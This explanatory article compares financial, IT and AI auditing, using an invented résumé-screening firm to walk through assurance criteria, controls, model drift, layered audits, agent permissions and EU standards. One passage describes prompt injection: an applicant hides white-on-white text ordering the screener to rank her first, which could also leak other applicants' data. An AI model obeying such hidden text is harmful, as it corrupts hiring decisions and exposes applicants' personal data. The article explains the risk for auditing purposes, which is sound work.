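# How auditing AI systems differs from financial and IT auditing: principles, methods and penalties

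## What an audit is, and the three kinds compared here

An audit is an independent, systematic examination of something against stated criteria, and it ends in a report that other people rely on. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. Roman officials gave their accounts aloud while an examiner listened. For most of the modern period, auditors examined company accounts. Later they also examined the computers that produce the accounts, then other computer systems, and over the past decade or so, AI systems.

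"Auditing AI" here means examining an AI system, not using AI to audit a company's accounts. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, also treats these as separate subjects.

Take an invented company, Pennard, which sells software that screens résumés. An employer uploads the applications for a job, Pennard's model scores each applicant, and the employer interviews people near the top of the list. Investors own shares in Pennard. Employers trust it with the personal data of thousands of strangers. The applicants have no dealings with it at all, though its scores may decide whether they get an interview. These people have different worries, and it takes three different audits to address them:

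- A financial auditor would ask whether Pennard's accounts give a fair picture of its income and debts. (Did it, for instance, book three years of subscription fees in the month the customer signed?)
- An IT auditor would ask whether Pennard's controls, meaning the procedures that settle who can read applicants' data or change the software, were well designed and worked all year.
- An AI auditor would ask whether the screening model behaves as Pennard claims and as the law requires. Do high scores go to people who can do the job? Do women, or Black applicants, get through at lower rates than others?

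A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to the other two. Pennard could have accurate books and strong security while its model gave lower scores to everyone who had taken two years off to raise a child.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Accountants call work of this sort an assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published a general framework for such engagements alongside *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. Audits of accounts have their own standards, but the framework covers them too. Under the framework, an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

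The three parties are the auditor, the "responsible party" who answers for what is being examined, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party may be one of the users but cannot be the only one. All three can still be closely connected. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives the example of a board that wants assurance about operations its own managers run. With AI, the roles can be harder to assign. If Pennard builds the model but each employer sets the score below which it rejects applicants, Pennard and the employer both answer for who gets an interview.

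The subject matter of an audit has to be identifiable, and somebody has to be able to measure it consistently. The IAASB distinguishes the subject matter, such as Pennard's finances, from the information about it, such as the accounts Pennard's managers draw up. In what the board calls an attestation engagement, such as a financial audit, the company does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring too. An AI audit can be either kind. Pennard might calculate its own pass rates for men and women and give them to the auditor to check, or the auditor might run a batch of applications through the model and calculate the rates.

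Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor uses to evaluate the subject of the audit. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) applies this to hiring software, where an auditor can check whether a system selects demographic groups at balanced rates, within a tolerance fixed in advance, but cannot audit the claim that the system is fair.

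Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and a large amount of weak evidence may not make up for a lack of good evidence. The auditor chooses the procedures and may have to add more if something unexpected turns up. If a party to the engagement withholds evidence the auditor needs, the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion. This rule is important for AI companies because many of them tightly restrict access to their models.

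An audit ends with a written report that states a conclusion. Even "reasonable assurance", the stronger grade of conclusion, falls short of certainty because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors use professional judgement, under separate rules, to decide how large an error must be to count (materiality) and which opinion they may give.

### Evaluations, certificates, inspections and advice

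Bogen (2025) finds in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warns that the words are losing their meaning. The differences are worth keeping because each activity gives an outsider something different to rely on.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may include both, but in an audit a qualified party also works systematically through records, technology and claims to give assurance to somebody else. If Pennard's engineers find that the model ranks good candidates first 80 per cent of the time, they have done an evaluation.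 An auditor would want to know who picked the test cases, whether 80 per cent meets any standard, and what happened to the results of the tests Pennard did not mention.

Certification is closer to auditing, and often depends on it. Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces an international vocabulary that defines it as third-party attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation* explains that attestation means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The customer sees a certificate, usually without the reasoning behind it. A bigger problem is that the certificate may cover how a company manages AI, rather than how its AI systems behave. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, sets requirements for policies, risk procedures and documents. Brown points out that a company can have all of those in excellent order and still sell a hiring model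 with biased outputs.

Inspection is the least settled of these terms. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as a function separate from testing and certification. In writing on algorithms it tends to mean a check on legal compliance, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes "regulatory inspection" as work that both regulators and auditors typically do, so inspection and auditing overlap. In practice, they differ mostly in who sends the examiner. A labour regulator using legal powers to inspect Pennard acts for the state, whether or not Pennard or its customers wanted a report.

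The IAASB excludes consultancy from assurance. A consultant agrees the scope with the client, generally works only for the client's benefit, and may help carry out the recommendations. The board also excludes "agreed-upon procedures", in which the client decides which checks the accountant will run and receives a list of findings without a conclusion. It tells accountants doing either kind of work not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in their reports. A fair amount of what companies buy as AI audits would probably have to be renamed under that rule.

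### Internal and external audits

An internal auditor works for the organisation under examination, to evaluate and improve its governance, risk management and controls. An external auditor comes from a separate firm and reports to people outside the organisation. Bogen grades AI assessments more finely by independence, from self-assessment, through assessment by a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider, to investigation with no limits on what investigators ask or how they describe what they find. More independent assessors tend to have less access. Pennard's own staff can open every file, while a researcher with no ties to the company may get only what any customer gets.

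The phrase "third-party audit" is also confusing. In the state laws of 2026, it covers audits by an outside firm that the developer hires. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reserves it for audits by journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with the company they examine. Strictly, such investigations don't meet the accountants' definition, because ICAEW considers it essential that the responsible party acknowledge its responsibility, and a company that reporters are investigating has not done so. AI auditing nonetheless began with investigations of this kind.

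### The financial audit

Modern financial auditing developed in the nineteenth century because people had begun to put money into railways and other large companies run by managers they would never meet. In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited accounts. Parliament dropped this requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. After the crash of 1929, the United States made audited accounts a condition of selling shares to the public. Today almost every country requires listed companies to have an audit. At a young private company like Pennard, a bank or an investor may require one instead.

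The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under a named set of accounting rules. The auditor does not promise that the company is sound or that nobody in it is stealing.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and soon collapsed too. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites the case as proof that auditors stake their reputations on every signature. Congress seems to have concluded that reputation was not enough. Its Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board to inspect audit firms, tightened the rules on their independence, and required large listed companies to obtain an auditor's opinion on their controls over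 financial reporting as well as on their accounts.

### The IT audit

By 2002 those controls were largely in software, which auditors had been arguing about for decades. When companies moved their ledgers on to computers in the 1950s and 1960s, auditors could either audit "around" the machine, comparing its inputs with its printouts, or "through" it, testing the program itself. The case for auditing through the machine grew stronger in 1973, when it came out that staff at Equity Funding, an American insurer, had invented tens of thousands of policies and kept them on its computers alongside the real ones. AI auditors are now having much the same argument about whether to audit around or through models.

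Outsourcing changed who wanted the results of IT audits. When a company sent its payroll to an outside processor, its financial auditor needed some assurance about the processor's systems, but it made little sense for every client's auditor to visit separately. A 1992 American standard, SAS 70, let one auditor examine the processor and write a report for all the clients' auditors. Technology companies began showing these reports to customers as evidence of good security, although the reports were not meant for that. In 2011 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded with SOC 2, a separate report on security and related matters such as confidentiality and privacy.

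A large employer would quite likely ask Pennard for a SOC 2 report before sending it any résumés, though it might accept a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, instead. It could ask for either even if no statute required them. Much of the demand for IT audits comes from customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

### The AI audit

Unlike financial and IT auditing, AI auditing grew out of the "audit studies" that social scientists have used since the 1950s to detect discrimination that nobody admits to. In these studies, researchers send out testers or letters that differ in only one respect. In the best-known study of hiring, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

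The same approach works on software. In each of the three cases below, the people who raised concerns did not need the owner's permission. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the flight-booking program that American Airlines shared with other carriers in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that American had built it for that purpose. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, rated Black defendants as riskier than white ones after accounting for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later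 confirmed it.

Paid audits came more slowly. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), called AI auditing "sort of an aspirational category". Laws then began to require audits. New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023, a rule that would apply to many of Pennard's customers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms, and Brown reports that the European Commission modelled the method on ISAE 3000. Brown says the big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for assessing risk. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behave, because there were hardly any criteria for this and each firm had to devise its own. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI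 audits and pressed for the ISAE 3000 model, so Brown's verdict that the framework held up deserves some caution.

Much of the legislation of 2026 instead concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify these companies' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against standards. Illinois passed a law requiring the largest developers to undergo yearly third-party audits, a national first according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September California's governor signed two laws on who may audit AI and how (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing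 framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One sets up a state register and, the Transparency Coalition reports, bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. The other starts work on standards. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license such auditors.

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois statute describes a profession that does not exist. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, a problem that hiring more auditors would not solve.

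### The three kinds side by side

| | Financial audit | IT audit | AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties | Management; accounting firm; shareholders and lenders | Management or service provider; accounting firm or IT auditor; customers and their auditors | Developer or user of the model; AI auditor; customers, regulators and the people it affects |
| Subject matter | Accounts for a past period | Controls over systems and data | A model's behaviour, a developer's practices, or both |
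| Criteria | Accounting standards | Control frameworks | Laws, the developer's own claims, criteria written for the job |
| Evidence | Ledgers, invoices, bank confirmations | Access logs, settings, records of changes | Test inputs and outputs, documents, sometimes the model's internals |
| Report | Short opinion in standard wording | Opinion plus a description of the tests, often confidential | No settled form |

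These kinds of audit overlap in practice. The Institute for Future Initiatives notes that when a company uses an AI system to prepare its financial statements, the financial auditor has to check the controls around that system if they are material. If Pennard used a model to predict which customers would fail to pay, and put the resulting figure in its accounts, its financial auditor would have to examine that model. The auditor would have no reason to examine the model that scores job applicants, unless a lawsuit over it grew large enough to belong in the accounts as a liability.

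## What is examined: accounts, IT controls and the behaviour of a model

Auditors cannot test a set of accounts or a computer system all at once, so they break it into claims small enough to check. Financial and IT auditors have settled ways of doing this. AI auditors still disagree about how to do it, largely because a model trained on data is harder to divide into parts that can be checked separately than a ledger or a billing program.

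### Assertions about past transactions

When Pennard's managers write in the accounts that customers owe the company $2 million, they make several claims at once. Accountants call these claims assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's financial controls together with its accounts, lists five kinds. (The PCAOB is the public board that Congress created after Enron.)

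- Existence or occurrence: the customers are real, and they owed the money at the end of the year.
- Completeness: Pennard has not left any debts out.
- Valuation or allocation: $2 million is a reasonable figure, given that some customers will never pay.
- Rights and obligations: the debts still belong to Pennard, which has not, say, sold them to a bank.
- Presentation and disclosure: the figure appears under the right heading, with the notes that the accounting rules require.

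Each assertion needs its own test. To check existence, the auditor traces entries in the ledger back to the contracts, and may also write to customers to ask what they owe. That would never reveal a sale missing from the ledger, so to check completeness the auditor works from the signed contracts to the ledger. Auditors concentrate on the assertions where a material error is plausible. Valuation, for example, is rarely a concern for cash in the bank but may be the hardest part of auditing unpaid invoices.

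Financial auditors have the advantage of examining a year that has already ended. Some figures depend on estimates about the future, but whether a customer signed a contract in May is settled and won't change before the auditor checks it again.

### General controls and application controls

An IT auditor examines procedures that are still running. Good results do not prove that the procedures work. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and not to infer that it works from an absence of errors in the accounts. (An unlocked safe may still have all its money in it.)

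IT controls are either general controls or application controls. General controls cover the whole environment in which programs run. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the accounting firm BDO, divides them into user access, program change, computer operations and program development. At Pennard, they would govern who can log in to the billing program, who approves changes to it, how staff check that the overnight jobs ran, and how engineers test new software before launch. Application controls are built into a particular program. Pennard's billing program might block any invoice that has no matching contract.

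The auditor first tests a control's design by asking whether it would do its job if competent people followed it as written. Suppose Pennard requires a second engineer to approve every change to the billing program, but the software lets engineers approve their own changes. The control fails on design, so there is little point in checking how often people followed it. If the design is sound, the auditor tests operation, meaning whether the control worked as designed in practice. The PCAOB ranks the tests from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. A control can have occasional lapses and still count as effective.

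### Why one test can be enough

An engineer who approves changes may be careful in March and distracted in November, so the auditor has to look at a sample of approvals from across the year. Software does not have off days. For that reason an IT auditor may test an automated control only once, on the following argument:

1. The auditor gives the billing program one example of each case its rule distinguishes, here an invoice with a matching contract and an invoice without one. The program handles both correctly.
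2. The program follows fixed instructions. Given the same code, settings and kind of input, it will do the same thing every time, and every invoice belongs to one of the cases in the test.
3. Nobody changed the code or the settings during the year.
4. Therefore the program applied the rule correctly to every invoice that year.

Most of the risk is in step 3, which no amount of testing the billing program can establish. The evidence has to come from the general controls, because if any engineer could alter the program and erase the record of the change, a successful test in June would show only that the program worked then.

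The PCAOB lets auditors rely on one test of an automated control for several years, a practice it calls benchmarking. After the first test sets a baseline, the auditor may skip the test in later years if the general controls over program changes, access and operations still pass and the auditor has verified that the control itself has not changed since then. Benchmarking best suits stable programs and purchased software whose seller does not let customers change the code.

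The argument can fail even for ordinary software. A program that calculates interest relies on a table of rates, and someone may change the table without changing the program. The business may also change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for files of positive amounts, which stops working once credits appear in them. Auditors therefore have to set a new baseline from time to time. The PCAOB does not fix the interval, but Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, says it is usually three years and that high-risk areas such as revenue are typically ineligible for baselining. Pennard's billing program would therefore probably need a fresh test every year.

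### Where the argument fails for a learned model

Now suppose that Pennard rents a large language model from a bigger company instead of training its own screening model, and adds written instructions, or prompts, on how to score résumés. The supplier's engineers trained the model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicted text well, and they did not write rules for judging applicants either.

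Step 1 fails because there is no list of cases to work through. A sensible score for one nurse's résumé is weak evidence about the next nurse's. Alexiou (2024), in *AI Risk and Mitigation*, gave a chatbot a story in which a company in financial trouble, after paying its executives large bonuses, asks its auditors to work longer for less money. When one auditor replied that it would be an honour, the chatbot recognised the sarcasm. When the auditor said only "Sure, I can work", it interpreted the reply as happy. Newer models may well get that example right, but an auditor could not infer much from this about the next rewording. A document's layout can matter as much as its wording. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from the American committee whose control framework auditors commonly use, describes a tool that found contract clauses accurately in clean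 PDFs but much less accurately in scanned faxes.

Step 2 also fails if the model's outputs are partly random. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates, so the same résumé might score 71 on Monday and 64 on Tuesday. An auditor who ran it once would see only one of its possible scores. A simpler model that Pennard had trained and then frozen could give the same résumé the same score every time. For generative systems, COSO advises companies to treat outputs as claims that need checking, and suggests that they may have to replace a simple pass or fail with tolerances on several measures at once.

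Drift occurs when the data change but the model does not. In another of COSO's cases, a system estimated a company's unpaid expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense, and staff noticed only when they compared the month's figures. Something similar could happen to Pennard if applicants began writing their résumés with chatbots. Scores that used to reward clear writing would no longer distinguish between applicants, and the change log would be empty because the model had not been changed.

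The supplier can also change the model without telling Pennard, which may see the difference only in the results. The PCAOB considers purchased software a good candidate for benchmarking if the customer cannot alter it, but that reasoning does not hold for a model that runs on the supplier's computers. COSO describes a legal team that discovered a supplier's harmful update through quarterly monitoring. The team went back to the old version within 24 hours, but the update could have been in use for weeks by then.

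Step 3 can still work if Pennard insists on a fixed version of the model and logs every change to the version, the prompts and the score below which employers reject people. COSO wants companies to put prompts and settings through the same approvals as other system changes and, where the stakes are high, to keep records of prompts, outputs, model versions and plugins. Alexiou would add the training data, because altering the examples a model learns from can change its behaviour as surely as rewriting code. With a locked version and a reliable log, an auditor who measured the screener's error rate in March could reasonably apply it to November, as long as the applicants were similar. That error rate would still be weaker evidence than the proof available for the billing program. The records are also often missing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers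 often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that poor system logs are a large part of why AI is hard to audit.

Sometimes an auditor can examine a person's work instead of the model's. COSO distinguishes between a manager who approves accounting entries based only on the AI's matching and one who redoes the matching. In the second case, the auditor can check what the manager did. This is harder in hiring. If a recruiter reads every résumé but in order of the model's score, and is tired by the fortieth, the model has still influenced who gets an interview.

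### Three layers: developer, model and application

With a rented model, it is also unclear whose system the auditor should examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes audits at three layers.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews how the company manages risk and quality, assembles a record of how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness, and how easily an attacker can extract personal data from it. An application audit examines whether a product built on the model, such as Pennard's screener, complies with the law and what effects it has over time. Mökander and colleagues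 want application audits to be continuous, since a single inspection would miss later changes.

Passing an audit at one layer does not guarantee passing at the next, because each audit examines something different. A supplier with a risk committee, good records and clear lines of responsibility can pass its governance audit, yet its model may still invent facts. A model audit that uses general tasks, without Pennard's prompts, can also miss problems those prompts cause. They might tell the model to favour "continuous employment", which would mark down anyone who had been off work with a long illness. Mökander and colleagues note that a model can do very well on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and still be unreliable in a specialised field. Even an application audit covers only the uses the auditor examined, so results for nurses in one hospital would be weak evidence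 about lorry drivers.

Passing an audit of an application also does not show that the underlying model or its supplier would pass one. If Pennard's screener treats men and women alike, for example, that is no evidence about where the supplier got its training data or whether the model would reveal someone's address under attack.

Mökander and colleagues argue against auditing only the applications, where people get hurt, because some faults are easier to deal with at the source. They cite research showing that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies improved their programs soon after the results came out, which suggests poor risk management to Mökander and colleagues. Governance audits are meant to find this sort of failure.

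Their scheme leaves a gap at Pennard. They considered governance audits for companies that build on other people's models, but decided that there were too many such companies for this to be practical. So an auditor would examine Pennard's product but not how Pennard runs itself. That would seem odd to an IT auditor, who would ask to see Pennard's prompts, approvals and change logs.

### Audits of how the parts fit together

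Some failures do not belong to any single layer of an AI system. For example, a program that converts PDFs to text might drop the right-hand column of a two-column résumé. The converter could pass its tests on ordinary pages and the model could score the text it receives sensibly, but the score would leave out half of the applicant's work history.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the research on what they call system integration audits, which look for faults of this kind. The aerospace industry has had such audits since the 1960s. Even so, Davis and colleagues trace the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to a failure of integration: Boeing updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots were not trained to counter its errors.

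They searched six databases in November 2024 for work that mentioned AI and auditing close together, and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened the rest by title and abstract, and two votes decided whether a document went on to a full reading. To qualify, a document had to concern an audit of an AI system and look at connections beyond the model itself, and 58 did.

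Those 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 qualities to audit for. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18. Technical performance was the most common quality, appearing in 69 per cent of the documents. The three qualities that specifically concern integration (whether the parts are compatible, whether anything is missing, and who has authority over the whole) each appeared in about a tenth of the documents or fewer. Most documents (65.5 per cent) proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one.

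Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard. The finding partly reflects their search, which accepted anything described as an audit and relied on academic databases, which tend to miss commercial auditors' work. The search also ended before the American legislation of 2026. Still, one gap matters a good deal for a company in Pennard's position. When one company's product depended on another's general-purpose model, auditors usually assessed the two separately, and the companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

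### Agents and their permissions

The boundary of an audit matters even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. Say Pennard upgrades its screener so that it can email applicants, book interviews and mark people as rejected in the employer's records. A bad score used to put an applicant low on a list, but now it can end her application before anyone has looked at it. An audit of the model alone would miss this change, because the model's weights are the same and earlier tests of its scoring still hold.

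The auditor therefore has to examine the agent's tools, the accounts it logs in with and the permissions attached to them. BDO advises auditors to find out whether an agent connects to a company's main business system as a built-in feature, through the same screens as a human user, or directly from program to program. They should then ask whether the company's regular reviews of user access cover the agent. In those reviews, managers are traditionally asked which of their staff still need which permissions, but an agent isn't on any manager's staff and may well be using an account that a manager approved for a person.

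Permissions also determine how much harm an outsider can do. COSO warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. An applicant could put white text on a white page telling the screener to rank her first. If the screener only produces scores, she gains a higher ranking, but if it can also open the employer's files and send email, the same trick might get her the other applicants' personal data.

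Human review does not necessarily cover everything an AI agent does. The FRC, which regulates auditors in Britain, notes that the person overseeing an agent may review its work only at certain control points, whereas with simpler systems people prompt each action. The auditor has to know what the agent can do between those points. COSO gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts. It posts an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, and changing the threshold takes more than one approval.

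The single-test argument still applies to permission checks, because they are ordinary software. An auditor cannot prove that Pennard's agent will never try to reject an applicant without a recruiter's approval. But the auditor can attempt such a rejection from the agent's account, confirm that the employer's system blocks it, and then check the change log to confirm that nobody has altered the rule.

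## What it is judged against: accounting rules, control frameworks and AI principles

An auditor can test whether Pennard's agent rejects applicants without a recruiter's approval because a written rule prohibits such rejections. Most of what people want from a screening model is vaguer, such as fairness, openness or accountability to the people it scores. Someone has to turn these aims into criteria before an auditor can check them, and the choice of criteria may decide whether the company passes.

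The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. Both measures are sensible, but a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Five tests for criteria

Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five qualities:

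- Relevance: the results help the report's users make decisions. An employer choosing screening software would learn little from how many résumés per second it can read.
- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. A check for hiring bias that covered sex but not race would probably fail here.
- Reliability: different auditors using the criteria in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results.
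- Neutrality: the criteria do not tilt the result. Pennard could not have its model judged only on the jobs where it does best.
- Understandability: the users can make sense of the results.

The auditor decides how much weight to give each quality, depending on who will read the report. Criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the public. An auditor cannot make up for unsuitable criteria by offering a lower level of assurance, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the auditor can narrow the audit to that part, but may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest.

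Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. The IAASB calls these established criteria. Auditors can't presume that criteria written for a single audit are suitable, and such criteria are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report. Brown says that most criteria in AI auditing are still of this kind, which leaves each auditor to decide whether they are suitable.

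### Accounting standards and IT frameworks

Suppose a customer pays Pennard $36,000 on 1 October for three years of service. Under both American and international accounting standards, Pennard earns the money as it provides the service, at $1,000 a month. Its accounts for the calendar year should therefore show $3,000 of income and a $33,000 obligation to the customer. If Pennard recorded the whole payment at once, it would report twelve times the correct income. The rule is reliable in the sense that two accountants working separately would get the same answer.

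Accounting standards work less well for estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and they largely leave out the value of things a company has built for itself, such as its reputation. But independent boards write the standards, publish drafts and invite comments, and investors have had decades to learn what the figures omit.

IT frameworks leave more choices to the company. COBIT, from the professional association ISACA, sets out 40 objectives for governing and managing IT, and companies concentrate on the ones that matter most to them. Two COBIT audits may therefore have little in common. SOC 2 reports use the American accountants' trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the company decides which of the other four to include. It also designs its own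 controls to meet the criteria. Pennard might require one engineer to approve a software change while a bank requires two, and both could pass. ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 security controls, and a company must justify any it leaves out.

This flexibility somewhat reduces completeness and reliability, but a single set of detailed rules would hardly suit both a bank and a start-up. It works tolerably well because most of the readers are business customers. An employer's security staff can read the list of controls in Pennard's SOC 2 report, notice that privacy is missing, and refuse to sign until Pennard adds it, which a job applicant could not do.

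The OECD's AI principles are far less precise. The OECD adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024, and more than forty governments have endorsed them. They cover well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, so they do reasonably well on relevance, but they fail on reliability. For example, they call for meaningful information about AI systems, appropriate to the context. One auditor might accept a page on Pennard's website, while another might expect an explanation of every score. The principles were meant to guide policy, so they did not need to be as precise as an audit manual.

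Principles can also conflict, which Verma and colleagues list among the obstacles to auditing AI. To test whether Pennard's model disadvantages Black applicants, an auditor needs to know which applicants are Black, but Pennard may have chosen not to ask about race to protect applicants' privacy.

### What an auditor can test in the AI frameworks

Several organisations have tried to fill the gap between principles and tests. The best known result is probably the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and lists about seventy outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. An auditor could check whether Pennard did the evaluation, who ran it, and whether the written results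 match the data. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so a well-documented evaluation that found severe bias would still satisfy that item, though other items deal with how the organisation responds. In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so an auditor who uses the framework should state which version they used.

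The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its AI accountability framework in 2021. The framework groups practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions and procedures for each practice. An auditor can use it to check where training data came from, whether the data represent the people the system will assess, and whether the agency set performance measures and met them. The agency still chooses most of those measures. The GAO wrote the framework mainly for federal programmes, but a private auditor could use its procedures for Pennard.

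The Institute of Internal Auditors updated its AI framework in 2024. The framework is professional guidance for a company's own auditors. It has no legal force and concentrates on governance and management. Pennard's internal auditor could use it to check whether the company has a full list of the AI it uses, whether someone is responsible for each system, and whether the board hears about problems. It would be less help in deciding whether a particular nurse's score of 71 was right.

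ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, dates from December 2023. It is also voluntary, but unlike the NIST, GAO and internal auditors' frameworks, it sets requirements that an outside body can certify a company against. Its annex lists 38 controls. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a company chooses which ones apply and justifies leaving out the rest.

### The European standards

The European Union has gone further and given some standards legal effect. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but states many of these requirements in general terms. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are jointly writing standards that supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows a cited, or "harmonised",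 standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

So far there is only one harmonised standard. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Council of the EU gives the second deadline as August 2026. By then CEN and CENELEC had published only EN 18286, on quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that EN 18286 became a harmonised standard that month and that the rest were still in development. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for hiring software now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

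General-purpose models, like the one Pennard rents, have no harmonised standards. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, but following it does not bring the same presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they may skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Companies could therefore rely for some time on a text with a real flaw that a critic has already pointed out.

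There are also doubts about the standards' neutrality. According to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, 54 of the 143 members of the committee drafting the standards represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55 per cent together (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). But companies employ many of the people who know how these systems work, and a majority of seats does not prove that the drafts are lenient. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

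Outsiders have trouble judging how much influence each side had. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for the IAASB's test, under which an auditor presumes that experts' criteria are suitable partly because the process behind them is transparent. The AI Act's presumption doesn't depend on the auditor's view of that process.

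### From a principle to a test

Under the OECD principles, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its output. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So Pennard could not safely assume that only the employer was responsible for appeals.

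Suppose Pennard and one of its customers, a supermarket chain, want an auditor to confirm that "people should be able to contest a decision". They might work down to a test in four steps, losing something at each:

1. A policy. The supermarket promises that anyone it rejects after a Pennard score may ask for a person to review the application. "Decision" now means a formal rejection. An applicant whom the model ranks 300th, and who simply never hears back, has nothing to contest.
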